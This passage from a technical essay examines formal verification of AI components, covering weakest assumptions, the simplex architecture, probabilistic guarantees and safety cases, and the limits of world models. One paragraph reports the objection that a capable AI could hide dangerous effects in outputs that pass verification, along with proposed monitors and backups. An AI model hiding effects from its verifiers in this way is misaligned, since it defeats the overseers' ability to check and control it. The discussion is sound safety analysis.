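Unlike a weakest assumption, this result depends on the states of the original model. In the temperature example, the model "d ≤ 1 always" has a single state, so adding either d = 2 or d = 3 permits that disturbance at every temperature, which is unsafe. The method would report that the controller tolerates no deviation from this model, although it tolerates any disturbance when the temperature is 8. The method would find this tolerance if the model had one state for each temperature. Meira-Góes and colleagues plan to study deviations that add states as well as transitions.

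The fixed set of states also explains why there can be several largest deviations. Suppose the environment has one state for each temperature, and we add a transition on d = 2 from the state for 7 to the state for 8, although the real temperature becomes 10. This is safe by itself because the state for 8 originally allows only d ≤ 1. Adding d = 3 at 8 is also safe by itself, but the two additions are unsafe together because the temperature can go from 7 to 10 and then to 12. A weakest assumption avoids this conflict because it can use a new state for each situation it has to distinguish.

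In *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) define robustness for physical systems with continuous variables as the largest set of parameter values for which the controller still meets its specification. Because they consider this set intractable to compute, they search instead for the smallest parameter change that causes a violation. Their example is a cart balancing a pole. The controller works with the normal pushing force of 10 newtons, but the pole falls at 20. A small violating change is a valuable warning because small changes are more likely in practice. A search that finds no violation does not prove that the controller is safe.

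### Checking an AI system that nobody can model

Computing or learning a weakest assumption requires a model of C, which may be impossible to obtain when C is a neural network. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Treating the model's floating-point numbers as real numbers would simplify the problem but make the conclusions irrelevant.

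The best reply is to move the network out of the component, as the taxiing study did, and verify something simpler that limits what the network can do. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes one such design, the black-box simplex architecture. An advanced controller runs the system only while a simple baseline controller could still return it to safety. The proof concerns the baseline controller and the switch between the two controllers, so the advanced controller can be a network even if nobody understands how it works.

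A version of this works for the temperature controller. Suppose a network may choose any change from −1 to +1 when the temperature is below 8, while a fixed rule subtracts 1 at 8 and above. The limits on d in the table are still sufficient for every possible network. At 7 the network can do no worse than the original controller, and below 7 even a heating command followed by d = 3 leaves the temperature at 10 or less.

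The approach works here because the fixed rule can recognise a dangerous command. For a system that gives advice or writes software, recognising a dangerous output may be as hard as the original problem. Another option is to distil what the network has learned into ordinary code and verify that code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists this as a research direction and illustrates its limits with a physicist who could write down an algorithm for steering a rocket, but not the one their own brain uses to recognise a parent. Hatfield-Dodds similarly doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks best suited to machine learning.

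### Effects outside the alphabet

A weakest assumption can cover only the actions in its alphabet. The temperature example assumes that the controller reads the temperature correctly. If a faulty sensor reports 7 when the temperature is 10, the controller heats and the temperature reaches 11, even with d = 0. The table does not show this danger because misreadings are not among the environment's actions.

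Andrew Dickson makes the same point about existing proofs in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. NASA's engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the result did not cover the physics of the landing or a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

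The problem is worse if the AI system looks for gaps. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reports the objection that a highly intelligent system could hide dangerous effects in outputs that pass verification. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. They propose hardware that reveals tampering, a monitor that looks for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and a trustworthy backup system that can take over. These safeguards help only if the monitor measures something that the missing interaction affects; a monitor that relied on the faulty temperature sensor, for example, would not detect the fault.

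Another reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. That is true only for interactions the model includes. Assumptions about interactions nobody thought of stay implicit, and alphabet refinement cannot add those interactions. For example, someone has to think of sensor faults first, but it is then easy to add readings to the alphabet and get limits on how wrong they may be, as in the vehicle example.

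### Assumptions that are too large to read

The temperature assumption has three states, but the countdown component's assumption has more than a million, and someone still has to judge whether it is true of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people do not have to understand a long proof, because a checker of a few hundred lines can confirm it. Such a checker cannot confirm that the assumption is true, because checking it against the world requires data that people have to collect and trust.

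However, the number of states can exaggerate the difficulty. The countdown assumption can be stated in one sentence, "avoid c if the twentieth most recent action was an a." A good tool would look for such a description instead of printing the automaton. Engineers can also replace the weakest assumption with a simpler, stronger one. For example, "d ≤ 1 always" takes one state and is easy to explain, although it excludes some safe worlds.

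People may not have to read the whole assumption. If a world model already exists, a tool can compare it with the assumption and sort the model's claims into those that safety depends on and those that it does not. For the model "d ≤ 1 always", the auditor would check four claims instead of eight. None of this helps if the component depends on long, irregular histories, but that dependence may be a reason to redesign it.

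### Guarantees with probabilities

Dalrymple and colleagues also allow guarantees that the probability of failure is at most some small value. The example of the frozen sensor and the corrupted reading showed that a limit on the total probability may not yield a single weakest pair of limits on the two separate probabilities.

Their definition of a world model has the same problem over time, because it gives a separate set of distributions for each state and action. Suppose a system takes two steps, the world can cause a failure in either, and the total probability of failure may be at most 10%. One acceptable model allows a failure probability of up to 10% in the first step and none in the second, and another allows the reverse. A model that includes both of these also allows 10% in each step, so the total can reach 19%, which means there is no single most permissive model of this kind.

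The overall condition is still unique, and a verifier can test any particular world model against it. But if different teams are responsible for different steps, someone has to decide how much risk to allow each team. An algorithm can list the options, but the choice depends on cost and responsibility. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set the overall risk limit through collective deliberation, and the same process could be used to divide that limit among the teams.

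### Evidence about physics and people

A model checker can discharge the assumption when M₂ is a program, but nobody can prove that the physical world satisfies it. Dickson considers this the most critical issue, because proofs apply to systems of symbols and the best available models of the world are rough approximations. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a world model leaves the problem unsolved, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to work on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and why.

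Dalrymple et al. and Dickson both use DNA synthesis as their main example. Dalrymple et al. suggest that an AI system could verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a bound. The world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease. Dickson replies that precisely predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a single cell, which was simpler than a human cell. The necessary data about the body's initial state are also missing.

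*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model has to be sound but does not have to be exact. The model can bound a temperature below 50 without predicting its value, and it does not need complete data about the initial state. The temperature controller illustrates this, because its safety depends on four facts and not on a theory of heat.

This defence is much less convincing for DNA. Suppose the component is a screening program and the property is that no accepted sequence causes harm. The weakest assumption is then that every sequence the program accepts is harmless. As when the engineer moved the temperature into the environment, the assumption repeats the original question, and someone still has to work out the biology. A narrower property avoids this problem. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If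 the property is that the program accepts no sequence on a forbidden list, the program can guarantee it without any model of the human body, but this guarantee gives no protection against a new pathogen that is not on the list.

Between these extremes, a weakest assumption can guide what evidence to collect. Like the threat model that Hatfield-Dodds asks for, it lists exactly the behaviour of the world that would make the controller fail. Each item can become a separate claim in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) emphasises that formal verification is only as good as the match between the verified model and the real system, and that its assumptions must be traceable. Where data are incomplete, it recommends structured expert judgement that explicitly records how uncertain the experts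 are and how far they agree.

Such evidence is weaker than a proof. Suppose engineers observe the world 3,000 times at a temperature of 10 and never see a disturbance of 2 or more. If the observations are independent, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of such a disturbance is at most about 0.1% per visit. At that bound, the chance of avoiding a violation over 1,000 further visits to 10 is only about 37%. The weakest assumption shows that the engineers should test at 10 and that testing at 8 contributes nothing to this proof, though it does not change these numbers.

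Past observations may also stop applying once the AI system is in use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of people driving more aggressively around autonomous vehicles after getting used to them. When this happens, the weakest assumption stays valid because it covers every way an environment might respond, but the evidence that people satisfy it is no longer valid.

Dickson also doubted that advances in AI would help with formal models before it was too late. AI has improved at writing proofs and code fast enough that ARIA cancelled its machine-learning track. But even with a better prover, measuring how often a disturbance of 2 occurs at 10 would still take experiments.

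When the evidence for an assumption is too weak, the remaining option is to change the component so that it depends less on its environment. The original Therac-25 was safe only if operators never corrected a selection and then fired the beam too quickly, and observing operators could not have guaranteed that. Blocking the keyboard until the flattener was in place removed this requirement and the need to predict what operators would do.
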